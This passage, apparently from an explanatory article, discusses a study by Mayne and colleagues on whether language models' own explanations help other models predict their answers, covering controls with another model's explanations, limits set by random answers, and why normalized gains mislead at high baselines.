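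No one has tested whether the predictors outperformed copying for the other 17 models, or whether explanations helped the predictors recognise the pairs on which the answer changed. The researchers have published the question pairs, so anyone with the tested models' answers to both questions in each pair could calculate the copying score. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged pairs would show whether the explanations helped.

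### Another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by pointing out which facts matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the first question. They used each family's three best models (Gemini 3 had only two) and excluded predictors from the families involved.

| Family of the AI under test | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Share of the gain that remained |
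|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage is small, at roughly 12 more correct predictions per 1,000 for the GPT-5 models. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the tested model's reasoning.

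In one example of this advantage, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5 on her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the paired record, the employee had more education and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's prediction for the paired record right when they read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other's.

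Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Models' access to their own written reasoning could explain part of their advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before answering, also had an advantage. In a summary of the work, the researchers add that models may have learned facts about themselves in training instead of observing their own reasoning.

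The other nine-tenths of the gain may still reflect something about the AI under test. Two models that give the same answer often do so for similar reasons, so one model's explanation may describe the other's decision quite well. But this part of the gain can't show that a model has reported something only it could know. The full NSG measures whether explanations help with prediction, while evidence of self-knowledge has to come from the difference between the two columns.

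### When the AI gives inconsistent answers

Vicki always gave the same answer to the same photograph and question. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may answer yes to a question once and no the next time. This randomness limits how accurately anyone can predict their answers.

Suppose that an AI always gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions, and says yes 70% of the time to the other 20. Someone who knows all of this should predict yes for those 20 questions and will be right on 14 of them, on average. The highest score anyone can expect is therefore 94, however well they understand the AI. In general:

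ceiling = average, over all items, of the probability of the AI's most common answer

Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by having them answer every second question many times. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B (about 93.6% accuracy) and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B (about 97.4% accuracy). The actual NSGs were 35.6% and 34.9%, so they conclude that inconsistent answers explain only a minority of the predictors' remaining errors.

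A researcher who knows the ceiling, C, can use it in place of 1 in the formula:

share of the achievable gain = (A − B) ÷ (C − B)

By this measure, explanations produced 46% of the achievable gain for Qwen3-32B and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models looked almost equal before the correction.

An inconsistent AI will also sometimes change its answer for reasons unrelated to the edit. If an AI says yes 70% of the time both before and after an edit, its two answers will differ 42% of the time. A researcher who selects edits that changed the output will include many of these chance differences, which no explanation could have predicted. Running the AI several times on each version would identify them.

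The scoring can even penalize an honest explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that both outcomes were equivalent and that it had chosen one arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the best prediction for the next dilemma would be a 50% chance of either answer, but the study accepted only a single answer as a prediction. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling both the AI and the predictor repeatedly and comparing how often they give each answer.

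### High baselines

Normalized gains become unstable as the baseline approaches 100%, because the formula divides by a very small number. The table shows the effect of one percentage point, and of a 2-point margin of error in the raw gain, assuming the baseline is known exactly.

| Baseline accuracy | One extra point adds to the normalized gain | Margin of error in the normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
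| 50% | 2 points | ±4 points |
| 72.5% | 3.6 points | ±7.3 points |
| 90% | 10 points | ±20 points |
| 98% | 50 points | ±100 points |

With 100 items and a baseline of 98%, one lucky prediction can raise the normalized gain from 0 to 50%. If the baseline is 100%, the normalized gain is undefined.

Averaging normalized gains across datasets can therefore be misleading. Suppose that explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 60% on one dataset and lower it from 98% to 97% on another of the same size. The normalized gains are +20% and −50%, which average −15%, even though average accuracy rose from 74% to 78.5%. Averaging the accuracies before normalizing gives a normalized gain of 17%. Mayne and colleagues combined accuracies before normalizing when they compared self-explanations with explanations from other models.

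Normalized results also depend on which predictor and pairs are used. Going by the accuracies reported for each predictor, NSG was about 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors but only 23% or 24% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy without explanations was higher. NSG fell steadily when the researchers tested Qwen3-32B on pairs that could differ in up to three or five features instead of one.

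A high baseline is most misleading when the AI is also inconsistent. If predictors score 92% without an explanation and the AI's inconsistency caps accuracy at 93.6%, a perfect explanation can raise accuracy by only 1.6 points, a normalized gain of 20%. A reader who sees only the 20% would think the explanation was poor.
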